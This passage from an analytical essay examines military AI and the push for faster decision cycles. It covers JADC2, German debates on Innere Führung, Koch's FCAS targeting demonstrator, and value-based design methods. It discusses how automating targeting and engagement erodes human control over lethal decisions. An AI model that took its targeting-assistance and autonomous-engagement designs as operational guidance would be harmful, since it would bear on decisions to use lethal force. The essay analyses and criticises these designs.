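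The American programme for putting such ideas into practice is Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), which is meant to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services. AI would sort the sensor data, identify targets and recommend to the commander which weapon should attack them. If a navy radar found a missile launcher, for instance, the system might recommend an army rocket battery because it was closest. *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, an article from the Marine Corps University, states that the OODA loop underpins JADC2. JADC2 mainly adds recommendations about how to respond to the network-centric warfare described by Cebrowski, in which the network showed everyone where the enemy was.

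China announced a strategy of "intelligentized warfare" in 2019, and Chinese officers have claimed that AI would let their forces overtake the American military. The Hudson article describes work on networks of undersea sensors and uncrewed weapons in the waters around China, with AI processing their data, and on software that analyses enemy radio signals and chooses the best way to jam them. These projects resemble American ones. Qi Jianguo, a former deputy chief of staff, has made a more distinctive claim, that an advantage in AI would let the Chinese military control human cognition. How it would do so is unclear, but the usual suggestions are fake videos and automated disinformation. If it worked, it would directly attack an opponent's orientation, which might have interested Boyd more than faster computing.

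### What officers and military institutes now propose

American army researchers use "decision advantage" to mean making "more timely and effective decisions than our adversaries". In *Re-Envisioning Command and Control*, McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) expect staffs to have less and less time for the army's seven-step planning procedure, which runs from receiving a mission to issuing orders. They propose software that drafts, analyses and compares possible plans at the same time, and keeps revising them as reports arrive. An officer could ask for an approach from another direction, or mark part of a plan and say "fix that". People would make the final choice of plan. This is the researchers' own proposal, not official policy. Its assumptions are also in tension, because the researchers expect the best AI to resemble an "alien" intelligence that people struggle to understand, yet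 still want people to choose among its plans.

*Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare Part 2*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University, proposes a model that would move people further from individual decisions. By its account, machines now collect and process information at the beginning of the cycle and carry out orders at the end, with people in between. The proposed model would place the human in "a supervisory position above the cycle". The operator of the air-defence battery would move from in the loop to on the loop.

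NATO's concept of multi-domain operations also includes speed. Werner (2026), in *Kriegstüchtig(er) durch KI*, a study from a research institute of the Bundeswehr (the German armed forces) in Hamburg, quotes a definition from the Bundeswehr's planning office. In this definition, the alliance coordinates military activities across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace to create overlapping effects "with the necessary speed". This phrase is more careful than "faster than the enemy". If an enemy column will arrive in four hours, for example, a brigade that finishes its plan in three is fast enough.

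Werner thinks the Bundeswehr treats AI too much as an accessory to its traditional weapons. He argues that a new technology transforms war only when weapons, methods and organization change with it. His example is the mounted archer of the nomadic armies, whose dangerous speed and reach required the rider, horse and bow together. But he also considers the transfer of the "decision" to kill from people to machines new in history. He devotes much of the study to its ethics because he believes German society will accept military AI only on a sound ethical basis.

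Rear Admiral Christian Bock and Major Mathias Schmarsow sum up the speed doctrine in *Gedanken zum Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz beim militärischen Führen und Entscheiden*, where they write that the winner is whoever "makes the right decision fastest and puts it into effect". They wrote the essay at the Bundeswehr's staff college some time after July 2022, and adapted the sentence from an old tactical saying that whoever shoots faster and hits better wins the firefight. Their version requires the decision to be right as well as fast.

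They also acknowledge, with unusual openness, that giving AI more autonomy speeds up the process but leaves people with less influence. They would let AI assess the situation largely by itself, because they see no legal or military reason for people to supervise that step. They say a person must make any decision that may lead to lethal force, and they accept that this limits the time saved. One of their reasons is tactical, and Boyd would have agreed with it. A fully automatic process that always produces the standard solution is predictable, and an enemy can exploit that.

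Bock and Schmarsow imagine a future in which the shell's flight time is the only delay between a report of the enemy and the impact, yet they insist that a person must still be able to decide. These two positions are hard to reconcile, because if the shell's flight were the only delay, the person would have no time to decide. Elsewhere in the essay they suggest a better solution, using AI to forecast problems. If software warns at noon that a battalion will run out of fuel at six, its commander has six hours to decide and does not need to decide faster.

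A German policy paper from March 2026, *Mehr KI für Verteidigung und Resilienz*, goes further than the two officers. Zowislo-Grünewald, Beitzinger and colleagues (2026) draw on an October 2025 workshop with 53 participants from Germany and Estonia. They list slow OODA loops among the Bundeswehr's serious weaknesses and recommend automating the "decide" and "act" steps inside an "engagement box", a zone that people define beforehand. Within it, weapons would in principle choose and attack targets by themselves, though a person could intervene. The paper also calls for a "human-in-command" standard with rights of decision, a means of overriding the machine and records that investigators can check. It assigns liability for errors to developers, operators and users. It doesn't explain how the override would work when an attack takes less time than a person needs to notice it, so for those attacks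 the human decision would consist of defining the box.

### How faster software puts pressure on people

Most of these proposals have a person make the decisive choice. A simple calculation with illustrative figures shows why the time that person has still tends to shrink.

A headquarters needs 60 minutes for one decision cycle. Analysing reports takes 30. Staff officers then check the result for 10 minutes, a legal adviser reviews the proposed attack for 6, the commander considers it for 6, and writing and sending the orders takes 8. New software makes the analysis ten times faster, cutting it from 30 minutes to 3, but the whole cycle still takes 33 minutes, which is only 1.8 times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of a process becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Here *p* is one half and *s* is ten, which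 gives 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Even if the analysis took no time, the cycle would be only twice as fast.

Steps that people carry out now take 30 of the 33 minutes. Spending more money on analysis can save at most 3 minutes, so any larger cut to the cycle has to come from the other steps.

| Stage | Whole cycle | Speed compared with the start | Time for checking, legal review and decision |
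|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 min | 1.0 | 22 min |
| Software does the analysis | 33 min | 1.8 | 22 min |
| Software also writes the orders (1 min) | 26 min | 2.3 | 22 min |
| Legal review runs alongside the staff's check | 20 min | 3.0 | 16 min |
| The headquarters aims for ten times the original speed | 6 min | 10.0 | 2 min |

Up to the fourth row, the staff still has its 10 minutes for judgment, the lawyer 6 and the commander 6, and only the order of the work has changed. McDowell and colleagues expect gains of this kind from running steps at the same time, as do Bock and Schmarsow. In the last row, software needs 4 of the 6 minutes, which leaves 2 for the check, the legal review and the decision. At that point the staff will probably check a sample of the results, the lawyer will approve categories of target in advance, and the commander will look at a summary. Each change may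 be reasonable when it is made, but together they can remove most human control without anyone proposing to abolish it.

The headquarters could instead keep the 60-minute cycle and give the 27 minutes saved by the first improvement to the people who check and decide, increasing their time from 22 minutes to 49. This is what "better decisions" would mean in practice. Whether a commander can take that long depends on how soon the enemy will act, so supporters of the speed doctrine must also argue that the enemy will leave commanders no choice.

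### The argument from necessity

Missile defence is the clearest case. In the earlier example, a faster rocket or a salvo of twelve left the operator less than two seconds for each decision. A rule requiring human approval of every burst would in effect forbid the crew to defend the camp, which few people on any side of the debate would want. Good engineering can add a little time. For example, a radar that detected the faster rocket at 20 kilometres instead of 10 would add about thirteen seconds. But an attacker can build faster rockets or fire more of them.

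People who make this case sometimes overstate how much it covers. A gun that shoots down rockets has a deadline set by the rocket's speed, its target is a small object in open air, and it protects the people beneath it. The same reasoning may not hold for a brigade choosing which village to shell, because the brigade's deadline depends on plans and its targets are among civilians.

Swarms, large groups of drones that coordinate among themselves, extend the problem to attack. Suppose an operator needs ten seconds to check and approve a target, and each drone finds one target a minute. One operator can then handle six drones, so a swarm of 300 needs 50 operators. If all 300 drones find their targets within the same ten seconds, the swarm needs 300 operators. Zowislo-Grünewald and colleagues want to use AI so that each operator can handle more drones, partly for this reason and partly because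 cheap drones can force an enemy to spend far more on shooting them down than they cost.

The vulnerability of radio links is another reason to automate, largely separate from speed. According to the Hudson article, Ukraine used remotely piloted Bayraktar TB2 drones successfully early in the war, until Russian electronic warfare units gradually learned to jam them. A drone that can finish its task by itself keeps working when the link fails. If a human had to approve each strike, successful jamming would prevent it unless the crew had chosen the target before launch. Crews can often do that for fixed targets such as bridges, but it is much harder for vehicles that move every few minutes.

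The last argument concerns an opponent who automates first. Suppose the headquarters in the table is at its 20-minute stage, and its enemy has the same software but no staff check, lawyer or commander. The enemy's cycle takes 4 minutes, so it acts five times for every decision by the headquarters. Bock and Schmarsow fear something like this when they write that without AI the Bundeswehr will not be fast enough. The Hudson article applies the same reasoning to arms control. If decision speed matters most in war, a ban on autonomous weapons deprives the states that obey it of their most important advantage and benefits those that ignore it. Violations would also be hard to detect, since a drone looks the same from outside whether or not its software waits for approval.

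Making five decisions in 20 minutes is better than making one only if the five are nearly as good. An enemy that has removed every check on its decisions may end up shelling empty fields or its own troops. The Hudson article mostly assumes that speed is valuable, but it too stops short of full automation. It warns that machines deciding on nuclear launches could start a war within moments, and recommends that people approve and carry out the plans that AI proposes.

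## Baudissin's case for more responsibility in technical war

Wolf Graf von Baudissin (1907–1993) saw many of the same technical changes as the advocates of speed, but he was more concerned with what they would demand of soldiers. Kutz (2003), in *Innere Führung*, describes him as a general staff officer who served under Erwin Rommel in North Africa until he was captured near Tobruk in 1941. He first wrote down his ideas as a prisoner of war. He opposed the Nazi regime on moral grounds, and many of his friends died for their part in the July 1944 attempt to overthrow Hitler.

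In the 1950s, as West Germany built up the Bundeswehr, Baudissin became the leading author of *Innere Führung*. Ulrich de Maizière, a retired general, later wrote that many contributors, including lawyers, politicians and churches, had helped develop the concept. But he credited Baudissin with much of the thinking and with fighting for it most visibly.

### What the founders were reacting to

In October 1950 the West German government asked a group of former officers, including Baudissin, how the country might rearm. According to *Ethische Fundamente der Inneren Führung* (Ebeling, Seiffert and Senger, 2002), the officers concluded in their Himmerod memorandum that conditions had changed too much to copy the Wehrmacht, the armed forces of Nazi Germany, and that they would have to create something fundamentally new.

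Baudissin's case rested partly on the army's recent past. He thought that the German military had long developed in the wrong way, apart from society and democratic politics, and that this had helped the Nazis to power. He joined the government's rearmament office in 1951 on the condition that he could take up the unfinished parts of the Prussian reforms of 1808–18, above all their idea of the soldier as a citizen.

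The Cold War was the other reason. *Preservation of Peace*, an article on the language of German defence, describes the memorandum's argument that stronger defences would give the Soviet Union less incentive for an aggressive policy. Kutz counts Baudissin among the few military leaders of the time who understood what nuclear weapons had changed. Baudissin no longer thought armed forces could aim at victory, because a nuclear exchange could destroy everything. He thought they had to avoid defeat and that their main task was to deter war.

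### What Innere Führung requires of a soldier

*Innere Führung* literally means "inner leadership". Baudissin's colleagues first called the concept *Inneres Gefüge* (internal structure), but the planners changed the name after opponents among his fellow officers mocked it as *Inneres Gewürge* (inner retching). Kutz prefers the original name because the concept covers how an army is organized and how its members treat one another, as well as how superiors lead.

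The soldier is a "citizen in uniform" who keeps the rights of other citizens and may take part in politics. Soldiers who believe that a superior has violated these principles can complain to a parliamentary commissioner without going through the chain of command. They also receive political education, because Baudissin wanted them to experience in the barracks the freedom they were supposed to defend.

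Baudissin still considered soldiers' duty to obey indispensable, but he wanted the task to justify discipline. For instance, a gun crew must stop firing as soon as it receives the order because friendly aircraft may be about to cross its line of fire. Drill that serves only to break a recruit's will has no such justification.

In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI-Based Defense Systems* (2021), the German defence researcher Wolfgang Koch describes how this works in mission command. Superiors set the aim, usually with a time limit and the necessary means, and subordinates must keep them informed so that superiors can make corrections.

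Baudissin also saw limits to obedience. He wanted military chaplains to explain to recruits that their oath was serious and that God limits every obligation, including the oath. Under Innere Führung, soldiers are therefore expected to carry out orders and to keep judging them.

### From longer range to the lieutenant's decision

Baudissin never set out his theory in one systematic text, so readers have to piece it together from speeches, memoranda and essays. His argument begins with the claim that as weapons reach further and kill more people, a mistake by the person who fires them does more harm. In a passage that Koch dates to 1954, Baudissin concluded that such weapons need people behind them "who know what they are doing".

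Armies have to spread out because massed troops are an easy target for heavy fire, and especially for nuclear weapons. Suppose a nuclear explosion destroys everything within 1.5 kilometres. A battalion that keeps its four companies together may lose all of them, while one that places them four kilometres apart will probably lose only one. But the surviving companies may have no contact with their commander. As Ebeling and colleagues explain, Baudissin expected that junior and middle-ranking leaders would have to resolve their own "small situation" without waiting for orders, and thought that their actions could decide the battle.

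Suppose a lieutenant has orders to blow up a bridge at six o'clock, before enemy tanks can cross. At ten to six, refugees start to cross. The tanks are still half an hour away, and the radio is dead, so nobody else can decide in time what to do. An officer who knows only the order will blow up the bridge at six, perhaps with people on it. One who knows the order's purpose can wait, but must judge for how long, because waiting too long will let the tanks across.

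Baudissin inferred that responsibility has to lie with the people who make such decisions. In the English version printed in Behörden Spiegel, high-technology combat requires "a lot of people lower down the line" to recognize and take on their responsibility. Of the four meanings of responsibility distinguished earlier, this is mainly the duty to decide well, since punishing the lieutenant afterwards would not save the refugees.

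The last step is training, in which Baudissin wanted the army to put people in situations that challenge their responsibility and let them experience the consequences of acting and of failing to act. In an exercise, an instructor could cut the lieutenant's radio, send in the refugees and then play out the consequences of whatever the lieutenant did or failed to do. According to Koch, the contributors to a later book on the subject quoted the passage on this training more often than almost any other from the Bundeswehr's founding texts.

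Baudissin's second argument was based on the nature of technical work. Superiors depend on specialists, so rank alone gives them less authority. He thought armed forces would have to organize specialists in teams and lead them cooperatively, as industry did. He also wanted close-knit groups, because the psychological strain of combat in a technical war would be severe.

Baudissin's argument was about effectiveness as well as morality. He wrote that "mere soldiers", who had only military skills, would not remain *kriegstüchtig*, or fit for war, in the long run. *Preservation of Peace* credits him with giving this word its modern meaning for the German armed forces, long before a defence minister's use of it in 2023 started a public debate. He expected the enemy to shell soldiers' positions and also use propaganda to weaken their convictions, and thought only convinced democrats would hold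 out.

That is plausible but harder to prove than the moral claim. Many armies have fought hard for bad causes, including the Wehrmacht, which practised mission command. Soldiers at the lower levels who act on their own initiative are responsible in Baudissin's sense only if they also answer to their conscience and the law.

### Automation and the "functionary of violence"

Baudissin warned that without moral commitments the soldier could become a mere manager and "functionary of violence". Such a functionary may be competent and obedient, like the lieutenant who blows up the bridge exactly on time, records it correctly and never thinks about the refugees. In a later essay he wrote that armed forces become a danger if they see responsibility only in functional and legal terms and always place the task above the human being. He therefore considered obeying the law necessary but not sufficient.

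This did not lead him to reject machines. According to Koch, he wrote in 1957 that automation would allow human intelligence and labour to return to work that suits human beings. In the air-defence network of 1940, for example, staff plotted radar tracks by moving counters around a table. A computer that did the plotting would free a member of staff to ask whether a track might be a friendly aircraft.

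The hope depends on the army giving the time it saves to the people who check and decide, rather than using it to attack sooner. Baudissin knew that technology could also dull judgment. The "uncontrolled pleasure in functioning" alarmed him because he associated it with resignation to technical automatism and with the unscrupulous use of force.

Koch draws on both sides of Baudissin's thinking. He wants democracies to be able to fight at machine speed and considers fully automated weapons justifiable in certain situations, if engineers design them so that people can still answer for their use. He also argues that armed forces do not face fundamentally new challenges as users of AI, because technology has long extended what soldiers can perceive and do. Baudissin's 1957 sentence, as Koch quotes it, does not support all of these claims. It mentions neither weapons nor the choice of targets,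 and relieving people of routine work is different from relieving them of the decision to fire.

Two Bundeswehr officers, Bodemann and Popp, write that a human must make the final decision and bear the final responsibility, and that anything else would mean abandoning Innere Führung through AI.

### Which words are Baudissin's

In *Ethische Herausforderungen digitalen Wandels in bewaffneten Konflikten* (2020), a collection edited by Rogg, Scheidt and von Schubert, Koch goes further than his evidence when he writes that the founders of the Bundeswehr knew in the 1950s that scientification would remove the limits on military action and accelerate it. He builds this sentence from two quotations, neither from the 1950s. The phrase about the "scientification and technicization" of the military craft comes from a 1965 text by Baudissin. The words *Entgrenzung und Beschleunigung* (removal of limits,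 and acceleration) come from a 2017 article by Frank Sauer on war in the twenty-first century.

Baudissin's own work supports part of the claim. Ebeling and colleagues report that he expected war to develop a momentum of its own and break through its limits, possibly as far as nuclear war, an idea they connect with Clausewitz. This expectation fits *Entgrenzung*. The support for acceleration is thinner. In their summary, he expected technical innovation and the general crisis of the age to accelerate, which is a statement about society. The texts quoted here do not show him predicting faster decision cycles. His case for responsibility rests on the reach of weapons and the dispersal of troops, so it doesn't need that prediction.

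The other quotations are better documented. Koch cites them from *Soldat für den Frieden* ("Soldier for Peace"), a 1969 volume of Baudissin's writings, although most of their dates come from Koch himself.

| What Baudissin wrote | Year given by Koch | Page in the 1969 volume |
|---|---|---|
| "Mere soldiers" do not remain fit for war | 1953 | 242 |
| Deadlier weapons need people who know what they are doing; the soldier may become a "functionary of violence" | 1954 | 206 |
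| Technical combat requires responsibility at many lower posts, and training for it | 1954 | 234 |
| Automation will free people for human work | 1957 | 174 |
| The "scientification and technicization" of the military craft | 1965 | 120 |
| A purely functional and legal view of responsibility makes armed forces a danger | 1967 | 184 |

The contents list of a later selection of von Baudissin's texts provides a partial check. It includes a 1967 essay on Protestant military chaplaincy, and Koch gives the same title and year for page 181 of the older volume, so the date of the last quotation looks right. The list also includes a 1965 text called "Innere Führung" and several texts from 1954, but titles alone don't show which text contains a particular sentence.

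Koch's English article for the Heinrich Böll Foundation is less careful with the dates. It quotes the warning about the functionary of violence, then introduces the sentence about armed forces becoming a danger with "he adds", and gives a single page reference for both. Koch's German chapter dates the two statements thirteen years apart. The English version also leaves out the word "legal", and with it Baudissin's point that a legal view of responsibility is too narrow. Koch elsewhere dates the "functionary" warning to 1967, apparently after joining it to the later essay.

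The remark about pleasure in functioning is harder to date. Koch's English article dates it to the 1950s and cites page 180. But his German chapter cites pages 180 and 181 for the 1967 chaplaincy essay. Page 180 may contain the end of one text and the beginning of another, or the earlier date may be wrong.

### When headquarters can see the bridge

A weak point in Baudissin's argument is its assumption that commanders will lose contact with their troops. German officers developed mission command in the late nineteenth century, when new weapons broke up close formations and commanders could no longer direct the scattered troops. Nuclear weapons gave Baudissin a stronger reason of the same kind. A modern brigade commander, however, may have live drone video of a bridge, the position of every platoon and a working link to the lieutenant in the field.

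In the example, the colonel might see that the tanks have stopped behind a hill to refuel, and order the lieutenant to leave the bridge standing for another twenty minutes. This would be a better decision than the lieutenant could have made alone, and it might save the refugees. But if the colonel intervenes every time, the lieutenant will learn to wait for instructions. Technology would then move responsibility up the hierarchy, whereas Baudissin expected it to move down. People at the bottom would carry out decisions made elsewhere, which is close to what he meant by a functionary.

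Defenders of mission command can answer that communication links fail, as Ukraine's drone crews found, and that officers who have never made their own decisions will not suddenly learn how when that happens. This argument is strong when the enemy has good electronic warfare units. Against a weaker enemy, an army might rely on its network for years and lose the habit of initiative without noticing.

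They can also point to the commander's workload. Suppose a brigade has 30 platoons, and each needs a decision every ten minutes. That makes 180 decisions an hour. If the colonel spends one minute on each, an hour of fighting requires three hours of attention. Headquarters have run into such limits before, as in the overloaded filter room of 1940 and the American command system in Vietnam. But if software prepared each case so that the colonel needed only fifteen seconds, the total would fall to 45 minutes. Central control would then be possible in theory, though with very little thought behind each decision. AI therefore weakens the argument from workload but strengthens Baudissin's worry about what kind of decision remains.

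The lieutenant also knows things that the network may not show. Koch, who works on combining data from different sensors, stresses that the resulting pictures of a situation never reflect reality accurately. They can have blind spots, and algorithms can produce objects that do not exist. The lieutenant can hear that the last cart on a bridge is carrying wounded people, while the colonel may see moving dots. The colonel may still know more about the area the lieutenant cannot see.

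The most convincing reply is that a network can carry information down as well as up. If the lieutenant can see that the tanks have stopped, the colonel does not need to decide. Cebrowski and Garstka had this in mind when they expected networked units to coordinate among themselves. Whether a network centralises command depends largely on who receives the information and who may act on it, and an army can decide both.

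Baudissin, however, believed that technical combat would leave armies little choice but to trust their junior leaders. If, as this reply suggests, a network allows either arrangement, an army needs other reasons to disperse responsibility, such as resilience when communications fail or respect for the soldier's conscience. It may also want to keep some decisions at the top. Baudissin regarded nuclear weapons as political weapons, and his case for initiative concerned the small situation at the bridge, so it does not support letting a lieutenant start a wider war.

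### How far the Bundeswehr followed him

Many of Baudissin's fellow officers thought that a democratic army was neither possible nor desirable. Kutz writes that these traditionalists limited the effect of Innere Führung at first, and that the Bundeswehr put key parts of it into practice only in the 1970s. In the 1980s, he says, it was often just a manipulative way to motivate soldiers. In 2003 he found that some traditionalists still rejected it completely and that not all military leaders fully understood it. Kutz taught at the Bundeswehr's staff college and clearly sympathized with Baudissin, but he also judged that the partial reform had greatly benefited the army and society.

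Ebeling and colleagues, who worked at the Bundeswehr's own institute for social science, similarly found that only part of the concept had been put into practice. Baudissin had assumed that politicians, soldiers and society would keep discussing what the armed forces were for, but they had not developed a stable habit of doing so. Such discussion matters because the lieutenant at the bridge can hardly judge what an order is worth without knowing what the war is meant to achieve.

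In *50 Jahre Bundeswehr, 50 Jahre »Innere Führung«*, published by the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, a commission at the institute used the anniversary to call for further structural reforms, on the principle that democracy does not end at the barracks gate. In the same publication, Detlef Bald described a revival of traditionalism as a danger to Innere Führung, while Hans-Günter Fröhling replied that Innere Führung works.

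The volume of regulations was a more ordinary obstacle to initiative. The Bundeswehr has never fought the large, highly technical war for which Baudissin designed his concept, so its history cannot show whether soldiers trained his way would make better decisions in one. When an interviewer asked him in 1969 whether Innere Führung had failed, he answered that nothing really unexpected had happened in the state, society or the image of war that would call the concept into question.

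## Designing military software so that people can answer for its use

Baudissin wanted the army to train soldiers for responsibility. Koch (2022), in *Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems*, asks what engineers have to build so that soldiers can exercise it. Koch, the chief scientist of Fraunhofer FKIE, a German defence research institute, starts from the premise that democracies must be able to defend themselves "at machine speed" if necessary. He wants engineers to plan for responsibility from the start, because once an attack is under way it is too late to add a stop button or make the system collect more information for its operator.

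Ansgar Rieks, a retired general who was vice chief of the German air force until 2023, takes a similar view in *If you do without superior technologies, you forgo the ability to act*, a joint interview with Koch in Ethics and Armed Forces. Rieks argues that if Germany banned military AI and its opponents did not, he would have fulfilled his responsibility completely but would lose every conflict. He also expects more precise information to make ethical rules easier to follow. Koch says he long believed that modern algorithms would clear the fog of war and allow surgical precision, but the war in Ukraine surprised him because its transparent battlefield is lethal. Good sensors can help a force spare civilians or find more people to kill, depending on how careful it is.

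### Assistance for perceiving and acting

Koch describes two kinds of software. "Cognitive" software combines data from sensors, observers and other sources into a picture of the situation. "Volitive" software, from the Latin for "will", turns a person's overall decision into a long series of commands.

Suppose an officer in a jet commands four drones. Cognitive software merges their camera images and radio readings and shows six vehicles on one map. The officer decides to have the northernmost vehicle watched. Volitive software then carries out this one decision by issuing perhaps fifty commands to pick a drone with enough fuel, plot its route, point its camera and set up the radio link.

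When the order is to attack, it is harder to say where the officer's decision ends. Software that chooses a drone's angle of approach, for instance, may also determine which houses the debris hits. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organization, illustrate the problem with three naval weapons. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that people made at launch. A mine that explodes when it recognizes a certain type of ship by its sound leaves more for the machine to decide, and an uncrewed vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat leaves still more. The researchers find no sharp boundary between these cases, and think experts have to judge how much freedom a machine has in interpreting its orders.

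### A responsible "somebody"

Koch finds the idea of a human in or on the loop too narrow. He prefers "accountable responsibility", which requires the whole system's design to guarantee that a distinct "somebody" is always responsible. He traces the term to the courtroom, where a person must answer a judge's questions. Designers should therefore be able to say who is responsible, for whom, and to whom.

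Koch's example in the interview is a frigate under attack from missiles that fly just above the waves. The crew sees them so late that the ship's defences assess the threats and assign weapons fully automatically. The commander is responsible for switching this mode on, and would not do so during Kiel Week, a maritime festival. Other people chose the system's settings during mission planning, development and research, and Koch holds them responsible too.

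He therefore considers fully automated weapons on uncrewed platforms justifiable in certain situations, and sometimes necessary. Koch (2024), in an essay he calls "somewhat provocative", adds the conditions that people other than the operator in the cockpit must consciously decide to use such a system and take responsibility for it, and that the operator must still be able to overrule it.

This is a better account of the frigate than a rule that someone must press a button for each missile, but it spreads responsibility over many people, each of whom can blame another. German officers seem to want something simpler. *How AI Learns the Bundeswehr's "Innere Führung"* (Hofstetter and Verbovszky, 2023) reports interviews with ten of them, who agreed that only the military leader who uses an AI is responsible for its use. One said nobody could trace responsibility back to a developer who had programmed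 the AI five years earlier. Ten interviews can't represent the whole Bundeswehr, as Hofstetter and Verbovszky acknowledge. But if officers expect to bear the responsibility alone, Koch's design has to record who else accepted which risk, or developers will share the responsibility only in theory.

Koch also wants to guarantee that human decision makers always have full superiority of information and options. No design can give that to a sailor with only a few seconds left to decide. The demand makes more sense if it applies to everyone involved as a group, including the planners who had weeks.

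### The demonstrator, step by step

Koch's main practical project is the Ethical AI Demonstrator, a simulator in which air force officers can try out an AI under realistic stress and find out where it fails. The demonstrator is for the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), which Germany, France and later Spain planned as a network of crewed jets, drones called remote carriers, and a "combat cloud", the software that connects them. Airbus hired Fraunhofer FKIE and the company DMI Solutions to build the demonstrator, according to Fraunhofer FKIE's *Explainable AI* (2021).

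*Ethics by Design fuer FCAS* (Grohs and Koch, 2023) presents a scenario in which the user controls the sensors of a drone that flies ahead of the jets to find enemy air defences. These include the SA-22, a Russian air-defence system mounted on a truck. Many civilian trucks and trucks of the user's own side look similar, and some SA-22s are even mounted on German-made trucks.

The user detects and tracks vehicles with the drone's cameras and signal receivers. The AI highlights the relevant ones and labels each with a type and a level of certainty, such as "SA-22, 96 per cent". The user must then identify every relevant vehicle, and can open a confirmation dialogue to examine any of them more closely.

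The dialogue shows a magnified image in which the AI marks the features it recognized, such as missile tubes. It also shows the confidence level for each type of sensor and which one, if any, was decisive in classifying the target as "hostile". The software then checks, as far as fixed algorithms can, whether the target complies with the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when forces may attack. The user then confirms that the target complies with these rules.

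An example with invented figures shows why users should see how much each sensor contributed to a result. Suppose one truck in ten in the area carries an SA-22, so the odds are 1 to 9. The camera image is four times as likely to come from an SA-22 as from another truck, which raises the odds to 4 to 9, or 31 per cent. The receiver then picks up a radar signal that is fifty times as likely if the truck is an SA-22, which raises the odds to 200 to 9, or about 96 per cent. A user who sees only the final figure may approve the target. If the software also shows that nearly all of the certainty comes from the receiver, the user can ask whether the signal came from a different truck behind the trees, in which case the figure falls back to 31 per cent.

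Koch wrote in 2022 that the AI alone was designating targets at that stage, and that people could see this as unethical. By 2024 his team had examined the observe and orient steps and was working on the decide and act steps, mainly by presenting users with dilemmas.

The plan includes missions with and without AI support, which could show whether the AI helps people tell an SA-22 from a delivery truck. The team has discussed scenarios with air force officers but does not appear to have published results from user trials. Koch's claim that such drones can pose considerably less risk to civilians than other weapons therefore remains a hypothesis.

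The larger project broke up in June 2026, when Germany and France abandoned the joint fighter, as Singsit (2026) reports in *Germany, France abandon $115bn new-generation fighter jet programme*. The manufacturers Airbus and Dassault could not agree on who would control it or own the technology, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Avionul european al viitorului e istorie*. Julien, in *The Death of FCAS*, writes that the combat cloud and the drones will apparently continue under the old name, but dismisses this as a fig leaf. By late October Airbus was interested in the fighter that Britain, Japan and Italy are developing, according to Euronews' *Airbus eyes UK-Japan-Italy fighter jet deal after rival collapse* (2026). Koch designed his assistance software for the cloud and the drones, so the demonstrator could still be useful, but it is unclear whether anyone is continuing the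 work.

### From values to requirements

The Bundeswehr's digital research centre funds GhostPlay, a project on AI for fast defensive operations. GhostPlay uses IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers for dealing with ethical concerns during design. There was contention over whether the standard should apply to weapons at all, and the vote on that question was very close.

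Hofstetter and Verbovszky explain the method with an imagined "Smart Gepard", an uncrewed version of a retired anti-aircraft tank. The developers first define the system and its setting, because a technology demonstration would affect different people than combat in Ukraine would. A specialist called a value lead then asks stakeholders what good or harm the tank would do, whether using it would violate a duty, and how it might change the character of its users.

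A stakeholder might say that a tank must not fire without permission. The value lead records this under human dignity, as "human authorization of fire", and turns it into requirements that engineers can build and test. For example, the screen could show a 98.9 per cent probability that the target is a legitimate enemy and count down the seconds in which firing would still be useful. A button would hand the engagement over to the tank's AI. The value lead then looks for threats to each requirement and adds safeguards, such as testing the countdown on data that the developers did not use.

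Hofstetter and Verbovszky claim too much when they conclude that this makes the ethics of an AI measurable. An inspector can measure whether the countdown is accurate, but an accurate countdown may show only two seconds to decide. The requirement for human authorization was probably meant to give people time to think, so it would also need to set a minimum time.

Australia's defence department published *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* in 2021, after a workshop with more than 100 participants from 45 organizations. The method covers who is responsible for an AI and how people can control it, trust it, use it lawfully and record its actions. In an article with the same title, Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022) describe how the company Athena AI applied these ideas to a targeting tool. Several of them worked on the project, and Bornstein works for the company.

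The tool alerts the operator to people and objects that soldiers must not attack. It recognizes non-combatants, signs of surrender or injury, and protected symbols such as a red cross. The team began with difficult scenarios from a former military lawyer. Lawyers, philosophers and engineers then wrote a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months. A risk matrix lists each ethical risk, what to do about it, who must do it and by when. The team can also trace every neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) to its training data and its results on video not used in training.

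If the tool overlooks a wounded soldier under a blanket, an investigator could use these records to find out whether the training data included such cases and who was supposed to add them. The records would not show whether the operator took the lack of an alert as permission to fire, which is a danger with any tool that only warns.

| Method | What it produces | What an inspector could check | What would remain open |
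|---|---|---|---|
| Koch's demonstrator | Simulated missions with and without AI | How many vehicles users identify correctly, how long they take and whether they open the dialogue | Whether soldiers would behave the same way in combat |
| IEEE 7000 in GhostPlay | Tables that link people's statements to functions, testable requirements and a risk matrix | Where a function came from and whether it passes its test | Whether the developers asked the right people and set the right priorities |
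| Australian method for Athena AI | A legal framework, named people for each risk and a history of each network | Whether the named person dealt with the risk and whether a network met its required score | Whether commanders decide better with the tool |

The Australian records would probably be the most useful after an accident because they contain names and data. But Roberson and colleagues were still planning independent tests of how well people work with the tool, and the Smart Gepard was only an example. Neither case shows that the method prevents wrongful attacks.

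### Can software check whether an attack is legal?

Koch wants software to check instantly which options comply with the law and the rules of engagement, and to tell soldiers when they choose one that does not. This is easy for some rules, such as a no-fire zone around a hospital, which the software can enforce just by comparing coordinates. Unlike a soldier's memory, this check is not affected by fatigue.

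The ban on attacking civilians is harder to code, because the software has to estimate who is a civilian. Koch suggests preventing the system from attacking automatically unless the probability that the target is a combatant reaches a set threshold. He acknowledges that a threshold of 98 per cent might imply that killing two civilians in a hundred attacks is acceptable. He also notes that military reports use "likely" for probabilities of 30 to 90 per cent. In the example above, a truck with a 31 per cent chance of being an SA-22 would count as a "likely" SA-22, although it is probably something else.

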